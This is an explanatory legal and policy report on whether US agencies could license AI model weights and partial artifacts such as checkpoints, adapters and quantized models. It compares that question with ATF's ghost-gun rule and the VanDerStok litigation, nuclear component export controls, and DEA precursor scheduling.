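# Regulating AI Model Weights and Components Through Administrative Licensing

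## What are model weights and components, and what is administrative licensing?

Administrative licensing requires people to get an agency's permission before they make, sell, transfer or export something. American agencies license guns, nuclear reactors and many drugs. They also license some things that are not yet finished products, such as a gun part or a drug ingredient. Since the start of 2025, the US government has twice tried licensing artificial intelligence, through a January 2025 export rule on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of advanced models and a June 2026 letter to the AI company Anthropic about two of its models. To license the parts and half-finished versions of a model as well, an agency would first have to know what those are.

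### From the training run to the product

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time the network gets something wrong. The weights work only with an architecture, the code that determines how the units connect and in what order the arithmetic runs. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma on the separate components of AI, likens the architecture to a building's blueprint and the weights to its furniture. That comparison understates the importance of the weights, since an architecture with untrained weights produces only noise. Trained weights and the architecture together are the entire working model, as a footnote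 to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 letter, points out. Anyone who has both, and enough computing power, can run the model.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers start by collecting and cleaning data. Then, in the main training run, or pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce the base model.

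Most companies don't publish the details of how they develop their models, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's whole process and how long it took. The larger model has 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards. On a cluster of 1,024 chips, about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished version, including about 47 days for the base model. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. By comparison, a leading commercial system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

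During a training run, developers save copies of the weights at intervals, partly so that a crash does not erase all their progress. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete, working set of weights as large as the final one. An early checkpoint performs worse than the final model, but one from the last days of a run may be hard to tell apart from it. Developers can also merge checkpoints. At one stage, Ettinger and colleagues trained two copies in parallel and merged their weights into one set.

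A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation, but it can answer questions when the prompt includes a few worked examples. The 32-billion-weight base model in *Olmo 3* scored 80.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 43.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The finished reasoning version scored 96.2% on MATH. The two MATH scores come from different test suites, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the later training adds to what the base model can already do.

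That later training is called post-training and has several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on example answers. In preference tuning, they show it pairs of better and worse answers, and in reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Post-training usually takes much less computing than the main run. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce an improved version of their reasoning model. This took about 4,700 chip-days, compared with about 40,700 for the initial pre-training.

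One base model can be trained into many products. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model, follows three lines of training from the same 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base: one tuned for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that skips supervised fine-tuning. The developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, released the base and four later versions, one after each step of further training. Other developers don't release the early stages. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen 3 32B without its base model.

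People can change a model without retraining all of it by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation, the extra weights form two thin matrices, and the computer adds their product to a matrix in the original model. For example, an original matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 pairs a 4,096-by-16 matrix B with a 16-by-4,096 matrix A, and the modified model computes with W + BA in place of W. The adapter contains about 131,000 numbers, 1/128 as many as W. It does nothing without W, but combined with W it can specialize a general model or undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests.

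Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which lowers its quality somewhat. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for a good home graphics card. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports with both civilian and military uses, addressed quantized models in a January 2025 rule. The rule's note in *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the export regulations, extends the category of foreign-made controlled weights to versions that someone has fine-tuned or quantized. The department announced the rule's rescission that May, but the note was still in the regulations in August 2026.

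Base models, checkpoints, adapters and subsets of a model's weights are all partial artifacts, meaning products of AI development short of a finished model. They differ greatly in what they can do alone. Developers usually split a large model's weights across several files, and any one file is useless without the rest. An adapter is also useless alone, but a late checkpoint can do nearly everything the finished model can.

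The last stage is deployment, when the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search, written instructions that set its tone, and filters that block harmful requests. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system around it. The filters are separate from the weights, so someone who has only the weights runs the model without those filters.

### Server access and downloadable weights

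A developer can sell access to a model while keeping the weights, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The customer sends a prompt over the internet, and the company's servers run the model and return an answer. The customer never sees the weights, architecture or code. The company can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, or withdraw the model from everyone within a day.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Researchers and small firms gain a good deal because they can study the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, but the developer loses control of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall open weights after release, users can more easily remove the safeguards, and the model runs where no one is monitoring it.

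Some releases fall between fully open and fully closed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model on terms that allow nearly any use, including training other models on its answers. Meta lets people download its Llama models but forbids certain uses and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Nobel and colleagues argue from cases like this that "open" and "closed" are poor categories for policy, because a developer can open one component and keep another closed. The documents that set such terms are also called licences, but they are private contracts or copyright permissions from the developer. Administrative licences come from a government agency, and the developer usually has to apply for them.

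Developers can copy some of a model's ability even when its weights stay on a server, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

### How an agency comes to require a licence

A licensing law usually has two layers. Congress names a category in a statute, such as firearms, and assigns an agency to administer it. The agency then writes a rule that defines the category in detail, and anyone who wants to carry out a regulated activity with an item that meets the definition needs a licence. Because this duty applies before any harm has happened, most disputes are over what the definition covers. An agency reclassifies an item when it decides that an existing category covers something it had not treated as covered, as the US firearms agency (ATF) did in 2022 with unfinished gun parts.

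US agencies ordinarily make rules through a slow, public process set by the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone, and then issues the final text, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. With an interim final rule, the agency issues a binding rule first, sometimes with immediate effect, and asks for comments afterwards. To do this, it must either find "good cause", meaning that prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest, or rely on another exception, such as the one for military and foreign affairs.

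Agencies sometimes issue major rules without proposing them first, though this is far from the norm. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that agencies published 1,177 major rules, the ones with the largest effect on the economy, between January 2013 and January 2025. Of these, 116 were interim final rules with no prior proposal. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116, and asked for comments afterwards on nearly all of them.

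An order to one company is quicker still, because the agency tells a named party what it must do or stop doing and does not have to draft a definition that would fit anyone else. BIS does this with an is-informed letter, which it sends to notify a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Competitors and the public may never see the letter. The Commerce Department used this kind of letter for the two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026.

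### US export control in outline

Both American attempts to license AI models used export controls. BIS carries out the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). ECRA directs the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled items, require licences for exporting them, and set up ways to inform people "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence. The notice provision is the legal basis for is-informed letters. The same subsection also covers any other action that is necessary to carry out the statute and that the law does not forbid.

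The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section (2024) exempts export control functions, with two narrow exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, which bind most other agencies. BIS can therefore take comments before or after issuing a rule, or act by letter, without having to show good cause. The President must still notify two congressional committees in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR. It is doubtful that this duty covers a letter to a single company, because such a letter does not amend the EAR.

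An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, if it is of US origin wherever it now is, or in some cases if someone abroad made it with American technology. BIS has jurisdiction over these items, but that alone does not mean that exporting them requires a licence. BIS puts some of them on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The rest are classed as EAR99, and people can usually export them without a licence. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item's classification, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The 2025 rule gave model weights their own entry, 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS classified weights as technology rather than software.

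That choice matters because of what counts as an export. Sending an item out of the country in any manner is an export, including emailing a file. Sharing or releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and BIS's *Deemed exports* page calls this a deemed export. The regulations treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. They leave out object code, the form of a program that a machine executes, and they do not count naturalized U.S. citizens or U.S. permanent residents as foreign. Release means letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or passing the technology on in speech or writing. If weights are controlled technology, a lab in California that gives a French engineer on a work visa access to the file has exported it to France. It is much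 harder to say whether letting the engineer type a question into a chat window would also count, and lawyers have argued about it since the June 2026 letter.

The EAR also has a broad exclusion for published material. Under the current text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website open to everyone is enough. On its face, this covers weights that anyone may download and pass on, but it is less clear whether it covers weights released under terms like Meta's. BIS still controls two kinds of published material: certain encryption software, and computer files that are ready to go into a machine tool or 3D printer and produce a gun or its frame.

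Extending administrative licensing from finished models to their parts raises the legal question of whether an agency can put a partial artifact, such as a checkpoint or an adapter, into a licensed category. It also raises the practical question of whether a licence still works on a file that its holder can copy, send abroad and keep. A licence for a gun part or a drum of chemicals works in large part because the item is in one place at a time, and whoever hands it over no longer has it.

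## How did the US gun agency bring unfinished parts under licensing?

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that extended licensing to unfinished gun parts and build-it-yourself kits. Gun owners and manufacturers sued, and their case is the fullest court test of licensing unfinished things. In March 2025 the Supreme Court sided with ATF on whether Congress had authorized the rule. In August 2026 a trial judge in the same lawsuit found the rule unconstitutional.

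### Two definitions of a firearm

Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, anyone in the business of making, importing or selling firearms needs a federal licence. Licence holders must keep sales records, mark each gun with a serial number and, in most cases, check the buyer's background. These duties depend on the Act's definition of "firearm", which has four parts. Subsection (A) covers "any weapon" that fires a projectile with an explosive, is "designed to" do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. Subsection (B) covers "the frame or receiver of any such weapon". The other two parts cover silencers and "destructive devices" such as grenades.

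The frame of a pistol, or the receiver of a rifle, is the main body of the gun, which houses the firing mechanism and holds the barrel and other parts. Congress singled it out, so a dealer needs a licence to sell a bare frame but not a loose trigger or barrel. Subsection (A) of the statutory definition of a firearm covers some objects that cannot yet fire, because it includes weapons that can readily be converted to do so. Subsection (B), which covers frames and receivers, has no conversion clause, and much of the litigation was about that omission.

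When Congress passed the Gun Control Act, hardly anyone could make a reliable gun at home, because the milling equipment cost too much. 3D printing and reinforced plastics changed that, and companies began selling kits that customers could finish in a garage. Some sellers argued that kits were not firearms, so they sold them without licences, background checks or serial numbers. Police found the finished "ghost guns" almost impossible to trace. According to the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), law enforcement agencies sent the federal government about 1,600 of them for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

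### What the 2022 rule added

ATF responded by rewriting its own definitions, while Congress left the Act unchanged. The agency proposed the change in 2021 and published the final rule in April 2022. Under the rule, a weapon parts kit is a firearm if its maker designed it to become a working gun or if someone can readily complete, assemble or convert it into one. The rule also defines "frame or receiver" to include "a partially complete, disassembled, or nonfunctional frame or receiver" that passes a similar test. This second change extended the idea of ready conversion to subsection (B), though Congress had written it only into subsection (A).

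ATF defined "readily" as describing a process that is fairly quick, easy and efficient, though not necessarily the quickest or easiest possible. It then listed eight factors:

- how long the work takes
- how difficult it is
- what knowledge and skill it needs
- what tools it needs
- whether it needs further parts, and how easy those are to get
- how much it costs
- how much of the item has to change
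- whether the work would damage the item or make it malfunction

The list is open-ended, so ATF may consider other factors. The rule sets no limit in minutes or dollars and does not assign weights to the factors. The same factors could be applied to a half-trained AI model, though the last matters less because the owner can copy the file first.

The rule's definition covers a forging, casting, printed shape or unmachined body only once it is "clearly identifiable as an unfinished component part of a weapon". It excludes a block of metal or a quantity of liquid polymer as too raw.

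To decide whether an unfinished part is a regulated firearm, ATF may now also consider any templates, tools, instructions or marketing materials that the seller supplies with it. In a 2004 letter, ATF had described its method as comparing the sample with a completed firearm of the same type. ATF's September 2022 open letter to gun dealers illustrates the change with pictures of two unfinished rifle receivers, neither machined in the key areas. Only the one that comes with drill bits and a jig, a guide that shows where to drill, is a regulated firearm.

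### How the Supreme Court upheld the rule

The plaintiffs argued that the Act covered no parts kits or unfinished frames, however close to completion. Judge Reed O'Connor, of the federal trial court in Fort Worth, Texas, agreed and struck down the rule in 2023. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, largely affirmed. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit 7-2 on March 26, 2025, in an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch.

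The plaintiffs lost largely because they brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule in all its uses. The government argued that a rule survives such a challenge even if some of its applications are unlawful. The plaintiffs' briefs did not dispute this, and Gorsuch accepted it for the purposes of the case. The government therefore had to show only that the Act plainly covered at least one kit and one unfinished frame, and it did so.

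Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit contains every component of a Glock-type pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit turned it into a gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. Under subsection (A), the kit had to be a "weapon" and be readily convertible into something that fires.

Gorsuch began with the ordinary meaning of "weapon," which linguists call an artifact noun, a word for a thing that people make. Whether something is a table or a novel depends mostly on its intended function, so people often use such words for unfinished objects when the function is obvious. An author may ask a friend's opinion of her novel when it is still an unfinished manuscript, and someone who buys a table from IKEA calls it a table while it is still in the box. Similarly, a rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. Gorsuch thought an ordinary speaker could also call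 the kit a weapon, given its contents and name.

He relied on the Act's wording as well as on usage. The Act lists a starter gun as a weapon, although it normally fires blanks at sporting events and needs work before it can fire bullets. The Act also covers weapons that someone "may readily" convert to fire bullets, which makes sense only if some things count as weapons before they can do so.

Gorsuch also used the starter gun to judge what counts as "readily". The Act covers starter guns even though their barrels are deliberately blocked and they are neither able nor designed to fire bullets, so they must qualify because people can readily convert them. An earlier appeals court decision had found that a person with no special knowledge could do this in less than an hour with a power tool from a hardware store. The Polymer80 kit takes no more time, skill or equipment, so it qualifies too.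 Gorsuch relied on the statute alone and did not decide whether ATF's eight factors were a sound way to judge other kits.

The unfinished frame was a harder case, because subsection (B) has no conversion clause. To turn Polymer80's version into a working frame, a novice mainly had to remove some plastic tabs and drill a few holes, which took minutes. Gorsuch again relied on artifact nouns, and then on how the Act uses the same words elsewhere. The Act requires a serial number on the "receiver or frame" of every firearm, including silencers, which have no ordinary frame, and weapons that are still incomplete. He reasoned that if the phrase covers unfinished and unconventional parts there, it should also cover them in the definition.

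ATF's past practice also helped. In classification letters from the early 1990s and guidance from 2013 and 2020, the agency had treated some unfinished frames as firearms, including ones no more complete than Polymer80's. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but they can still treat a long and consistent reading as evidence of what the statute means. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the justices that his clients had no "quarrel" with the older practice, which amounted to conceding that subsection (B) covers some unfinished frames.

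Gorsuch reasoned that some kits are too incomplete to be weapons, just as a heap of sand stops being a heap once enough grains are removed. He did not say where that point lies, and he left open how much weight ATF may give to jigs and instructions. The reasoning also did not automatically extend to other laws. The plaintiffs had warned that ATF might next classify the receiver of the AR-15, a popular semiautomatic rifle, as an unfinished machinegun. Gorsuch answered that machineguns fall under a different statute with different language, and that the government had disclaimed any such reading.

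### The case against the rule

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had known how to regulate gun parts in general and had decided to stop. The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 had defined a firearm to include "any part or parts of such weapon", but in 1968 Congress replaced that phrase with "the frame or receiver". Gorsuch replied that the narrower law could still cover some kits, and noted that ATF itself did not claim power over loose triggers or barrels.

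Thomas then noted that subsection (B) is the only one of the definition's four parts that does not mention conversion or combinations of parts. Subsection (A) covers weapons that people can readily convert, and the provisions on silencers and destructive devices cover combinations of parts. Courts normally presume that when Congress includes words in one provision and omits them from its neighbour, it does so on purpose. ATF had made this argument in a New York lawsuit in January 2021, writing that an unfinished frame is not a firearm "simply because" someone could readily convert it into one. Thomas ended the point by quoting what Gorsuch had written in 2020 about another ATF rule: "The law hasn't changed, only an agency's interpretation of it."

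He did not think the artifact-noun argument could fill the gap. People speak loosely about tables and novels, but courts presume that Congress drafts with more care. He pointed to a 1912 tariff case in which the Supreme Court had distinguished pearls drilled for a necklace from pearls already strung into one. He also thought a kit differed from a rifle in pieces, because the rifle only needs reassembling, while the kit must first be drilled and cut. He thought Congress had to name starter guns because they are not normally weapons, so their inclusion was no evidence that the law covered other unfinished objects. If the text was still ambiguous, he would have applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The Court had used that rule in 1992 for a company that sold a pistol with a kit for turning it into a short-barrelled rifle.

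Both dissenters objected to the test for facial challenges. Thomas imagined a statute that defines a motorcycle as a two-wheeled motor vehicle with pedals, and an agency rule that extends the term to any motorized vehicle. The rule would survive the test because some of the vehicles it covers really are motorcycles, even though its definition is obviously wrong. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point. The test comes from challenges to statutes, where judges have reason to be reluctant to strike down the whole law. Applied to agency rules, it would protect almost any definition from a general challenge and force people to contest it product by product.

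Alito agreed that the Act covers the two Polymer80 products, and he would have joined the majority if he had been sure that one valid application was enough to uphold the agency's definition. Eight of the nine justices therefore accepted that the Act covers at least a nearly finished kit and a nearly finished frame. The majority did not decide whether one valid application is always enough. It applied that test because the plaintiffs had not contested it, and it left the correct test for a later case.

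Thomas's argument about subsection (B) is the hardest to answer from the text of the definition alone. Gorsuch's answer depends on facts particular to this Act, including the serial-number provision, three decades of agency letters and the plaintiffs' concession. He also wrote that Congress does not always use artifact nouns (words for things people make) to cover incomplete objects. So an agency with a different statute could not simply cite *VanDerStok* to read every noun in that statute as covering unfinished versions.

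### Why the bump-stock rule failed

Nine months earlier, in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), ATF had lost a case over its reclassification of bump stocks by six votes to three. A bump stock replaces a semiautomatic rifle's ordinary stock and lets the rest of the rifle slide back and forth. Recoil pushes the rifle back, the shooter's non-trigger hand pushes it forward, and the trigger rapidly and repeatedly bumps against a stationary finger. ATF had told manufacturers in letters that most of these devices were not machineguns. After a gunman used them in the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, ATF issued a rule in 2018 classifying them as machineguns, which civilians generally may not own.

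The National Firearms Act defines a machinegun as a weapon that fires "automatically more than one shot", with no reloading by hand, "by a single function of the trigger". Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a rifle with a bump stock fires only one shot per function of the trigger, because the trigger has to reset and move again between shots. He also concluded that the firing is not automatic, because the shooter must keep pushing the rifle forward. The three dissenting justices thought "a single function of the trigger" meant a single pull by the shooter. ATF has since accepted the majority's reading in its regulations. My2AToday (2026), a gun-rights blog, reported in April that the agency was deleting the two sentences on bump stocks from each of three definitions.

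Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett voted against ATF in *Cargill* and for it in *VanDerStok*. ATF had authority over conversion parts in both cases, since the machinegun definition covers parts designed to turn a weapon into a machinegun. But a finished Polymer80 kit is a pistol, while a rifle with a bump stock attached was, on the majority's reading, still not a machinegun. The 1934 definition described a mechanism, so ATF had little room to argue from the device's purpose or danger.

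### The August 2026 ruling

After the Supreme Court sent the case back to Judge O'Connor, two plaintiffs continued it as *Defense Distributed v. Blanche*. They were the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and Defense Distributed, a Texas company that sells kits and is known for its litigation over downloadable gun files. Both sides agreed that the constitutional questions were still open, because the justices had decided in *VanDerStok* only whether the rule fit the Gun Control Act. On August 17, 2026, O'Connor ruled for the plaintiffs on two of those questions.

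O'Connor held first that the rule was too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which requires a law that carries penalties to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and not to leave enforcement to officials' discretion. Josh C describes the 29-page opinion in detail in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*. O'Connor objected that the eight factors were not exclusive and that the rule gave no threshold for weighing them, so applying them came down to "guesswork and intuition". He made the same objection to "clearly identifiable", since the rule does not fix the point between a block of metal and a complete firearm at which an object becomes regulated. The Center Square, a news service, quotes him as writing that the decision "is left to the subjective determination of the ATF".

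The justices had already disagreed in 2025 about how easily businesses could tell which kits and frames were covered. Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, thought a business acting in good faith might have real difficulty. He was somewhat reassured that the government can punish licensing, record-keeping and serial-number violations only if they are wilful, meaning that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. For background-check violations, however, the government need only show that the person knew the facts, and Kavanaugh saw a possible fair-notice problem there. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the worry unfounded because manufacturers can send ATF a sample and ask for a classification before they sell anything, as many have done for decades.

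O'Connor's reasoning also has a problem. The word "readily" comes from the Act, and ATF listed eight factors to try to make it more definite. If those factors are too vague, the word alone would seem vaguer still, yet the Supreme Court had just applied it to a kit without trouble. The starter gun gives some guidance, since work that takes a novice less than an hour with everyday tools is covered. O'Connor's criticism is stronger for kits that need several hours or a specialised machine, and for "clearly identifiable", which is ATF's own phrase.

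O'Connor also held that the rule violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. Under the Supreme Court's current approach, once the amendment covers an activity, the government must show that a restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. O'Connor treated making and repairing one's own firearms as covered, noting that the parties did not appear to dispute it. The government compared the rule to colonial laws on testing gun barrels and old laws on storing gunpowder. He found that both mainly aimed to prevent accidents and had little to do with tracing home-made guns. He also wrote that the rule "contradicts the actual historical tradition of personal gunsmithing", as quoted in The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026).

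The government won on the other three claims, which the plaintiffs had brought under the Administrative Procedure Act. ATF could probably fix the vagueness with a more precise rule, such as one with a time limit or a list of covered stages of manufacture, but redrafting the same requirement would not fix a Second Amendment violation. The Second Amendment holding is specific to guns, but the vagueness doctrine applies to any licensing rule that carries penalties.

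According to Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer Gun*, O'Connor barred the government from enforcing the two provisions against Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's current and future members. The order covers only Defense Distributed's M1911 80% frames, G80 build kit, unfinished receiver and grip module. He did not strike down the 2022 rule nationwide, so it still applies to everyone else. *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* (Cat Outdoors, 2026), on a gun-enthusiast site, points out the odd result that a person can gain the injunction's protection by joining the foundation.

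It is unclear whether the government appealed within the 60 days it had after the final judgment of August 18. The gun-control group Everytown Law called for an appeal, while Gun Owners of America urged the Justice Department to let the ruling stand. In November the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling That Tossed ‘Ghost Gun’* described the ruling as a setback for such regulation and reported no appeal. The Justice Department had defended the rule in court under President Trump. But according to the Associated Press' *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*, it chose not to appeal a different Texas ruling from the same month, on the registration of silencers and some other guns, and then stopped enforcing those requirements in most of the country. ATF is conducting a legal review of the frame-or-receiver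 rule and would publish a proposal before changing it.

A government that treats an unfinished part as the finished product also risks giving the part's owner the rights that come with the product, as well as the duties. In September 2026 Judge Maryellen Noreika held that Delaware's ban on unfinished frames violated the Second Amendment. She noted that federal law already classes a gun's frame as a firearm, and took this as a sign that unfinished frames are not functionally different from guns and have the same constitutional protection.

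### The test for an unfinished item

Together, the decisions make the finished product the starting point for deciding what the licensing law covers. If that product would fall outside the licensed category, as the rifle with a bump stock did, its parts and accessories cannot bring it in. A statute that defines its category by mechanism is harder for an agency to extend than one that uses a general noun like "weapon".

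The agency needs a basis in the statute for regulating incomplete versions. An express clause such as "may readily be converted" is the safest. Without one, the agency has to argue from the ordinary meaning of the noun, the use of the same word elsewhere in the statute and its own past practice. *VanDerStok* shows that this can be enough, at least for an item that can be finished in minutes.

The next question is what time, skill, tools and money someone would need to finish the particular item. The Supreme Court answered it by comparing the kit with an example in the statute. It has not yet decided a case about a kit that takes a day to finish or one that needs a professional's workshop. Makers and sellers of such items can still bring an as-applied challenge, arguing that the rule is unlawful for their product even if it is lawful for others.

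The last requirement, fair notice, is the least settled. O'Connor's ruling comes from one trial judge and conflicts with Sotomayor's view that manufacturers can resolve their doubts by asking the agency. But Kavanaugh's concurrence makes the requirement risky to ignore, because he was part of the majority that upheld the rule. An agency can reduce the risk by clarifying the boundary with a numerical threshold, worked examples or a procedure for advance rulings. A numerical threshold, however, also makes it easier for a manufacturer to stop just short of the boundary.

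## How do other licensing laws reach components and precursors?

ATF had to argue from the meaning of "weapon" and from its own old letters because Congress had not addressed unfinished frames. The statutes on nuclear exports, drugs and medical devices, by contrast, all mention components or precursors. In export control, BIS has written its own detailed definition for parts. These rules differ considerably in their wording and in how much proof an agency needs before it can require a licence.

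### Nuclear parts

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024) defines a "production facility" as equipment that can make significant amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium, or any "important component part especially designed" for that equipment. The Commission, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), decides which parts qualify. The definition of a "utilization facility", which covers reactors, has a matching clause. The Department of Energy's *Utilization Facility* entry repeats that clause but has the department decide which parts qualify. A part that meets one of these definitions is legally a facility, so the agency doesn't have to show that a pump, for example, is an unfinished reactor.

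Congress added a separate power over exports in 1978, in section 109(b) of the Act. The section as codified directs the NRC to determine, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Energy and Commerce, which of these component parts, and which other items or substances, are especially relevant to export control because of their "significance for nuclear explosive purposes". Nobody may export a part the NRC has identified without an NRC licence. Before issuing one, the NRC must find that international safeguards will apply to the part, that nobody will use it for a nuclear explosive, and that it will not go on to another country without American consent. The NRC must also determine in writing that the licence would not harm national security. The executive branch can block a licence by advising that the export would harm national security.

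The nuclear test in section 109(b) depends on what the maker designed the part for and how much the part matters to a weapons programme, whereas the ATF rule depends on how easily someone can finish the item. Section 109(b) does not require the NRC to estimate how long a buyer would need to turn the part into a working facility.

The NRC's regulations use a slightly wider phrase than the Act, "especially designed or prepared", which comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The NRC applies it to components for reactors and for plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make heavy water, among others. Appendices to the regulations list these components in detail. The reactor list in the Federal Register (2014) includes pressure vessels, control rods and zirconium tubes, and ends with any other component especially designed or prepared for a reactor. The NRC describes these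 lists as illustrative, so a part can need a licence even if it is not listed.

The list specifies dimensions for some parts of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. It covers rotor tubes with walls no thicker than 12 millimetres and diameters between 75 and 650 millimetres, made of certain very strong, light materials. It also covers complete rotor assemblies, even if the supplier delivers them only partly assembled. According to a note to the list, the parts that do not spin are not hard to make and need no unusual materials, but a centrifuge plant needs so many of them that a large order can reveal what the buyer is building.

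The NRC can change the lists quickly. The United States belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries agree on common export guidelines, and the NRC updates its appendices to match. In 2014 it did so without asking for comments, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts foreign affairs functions. A later update changed the list for reprocessing plants (Federal Register, 2021). As of July 2026, the agency planned another rule on its export requirements for September 1, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) showed no earlier proposal for it. This section describes the regulations as they stood in July 2026 or earlier.

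The Commerce Department regulates most exports of equipment that also has non-nuclear uses. eCFR's *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material* gives bulk zirconium, maraging steel (a very strong alloy) and reactor simulators as examples. Exporters can ship lesser reactor components under a general licence, which requires no application. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General license for the export of nuclear reactor components* limits this licence to listed destinations. The licence also covers some parts "in semifabricated form" that a factory in a listed country will finish or repair. Exporters cannot use it to ship a reactor in pieces, because the Code requires a facility licence if separate exports would add up to an essentially complete reactor.

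An aggregation rule like this would suit a model whose developer splits the weights across many files. The rest of the nuclear system fits less well because the NRC defines "export" as physically transferring equipment or material to someone abroad. Emailing a file abroad counts as an export under the EAR but would not meet that definition.

### Drug precursors

Drug law extends control from a finished product to its ingredient in the fewest steps. Under the Controlled Substances Act, the government places dangerous drugs in five schedules, with the strictest rules for Schedule I. To add a drug, the Attorney General ordinarily has to find that it has a potential for abuse and meets the criteria for a particular schedule. The Attorney General has delegated this job to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The Act also requires a scientific and medical evaluation from the Secretary of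 Health and Human Services, and the drug may not be controlled if the Secretary recommends against it. The rule then goes through formal rulemaking, with an opportunity for a hearing.

Section 811(e) removes nearly all of these requirements for an immediate precursor. DEA may place one in the same schedule as the drug it is used to make, or in a less strict one, without the usual findings or those procedures. The U.S. Code's *Schedules of controlled substances* repeats the exception where it lists the findings for each schedule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control of immediate precursors* lets DEA's Administrator schedule a precursor by publishing an order in the Federal Register.

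DEA still has to show that the substance is an immediate precursor. Under the Act, this means that the substance is the principal compound used, or produced mainly for use, in making the drug, that it is an immediate chemical intermediary in that process, and that controlling it is necessary to prevent, curtail or limit the drug's manufacture. DEA does not have to show that anyone would want to take the precursor or that taking it would harm them.

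In 2010 DEA used this power on ANPP, a chemical one reaction away from fentanyl that illegal laboratories were using to make the drug. Fentanyl is in Schedule II, so DEA put ANPP there too. Anyone handling ANPP now needs a DEA registration and must meet Schedule II's security and record-keeping rules. DEA proposed the change in 2008 and took comments, although section 811(e) excused it from the Act's own procedures.

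Congress also limited how far back in the production chain this power reaches. Once DEA has scheduled a substance as an immediate precursor, it may not schedule other substances "solely because they are its precursors". DEA therefore could not schedule NPP, the chemical from which those laboratories made ANPP, just because it is a precursor to ANPP. Instead, in 2007, it put NPP on a separate list of chemicals, whose distributors must register, keep records and report suspicious orders.

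Section 811(e) rests on the presumption that an immediate precursor is as dangerous as the drug it becomes. That is reasonable for ANPP, which has little use apart from making fentanyl and related drugs. It would be less reasonable for a chemical with many legitimate uses, which is partly why the definition requires that the precursor be the principal compound used to make the drug and that controlling it be shown to be necessary.

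### "Specially designed" parts in export control

BIS has less guidance from its statute. Under ECRA, an "item" can be a part or a finished machine, but BIS itself worked out which parts go with which machines. Many entries on the Commerce Control List cover parts that are "specially designed" for the listed product. BIS adopted the current definition of that term in a rule published in the Federal Register (2013).

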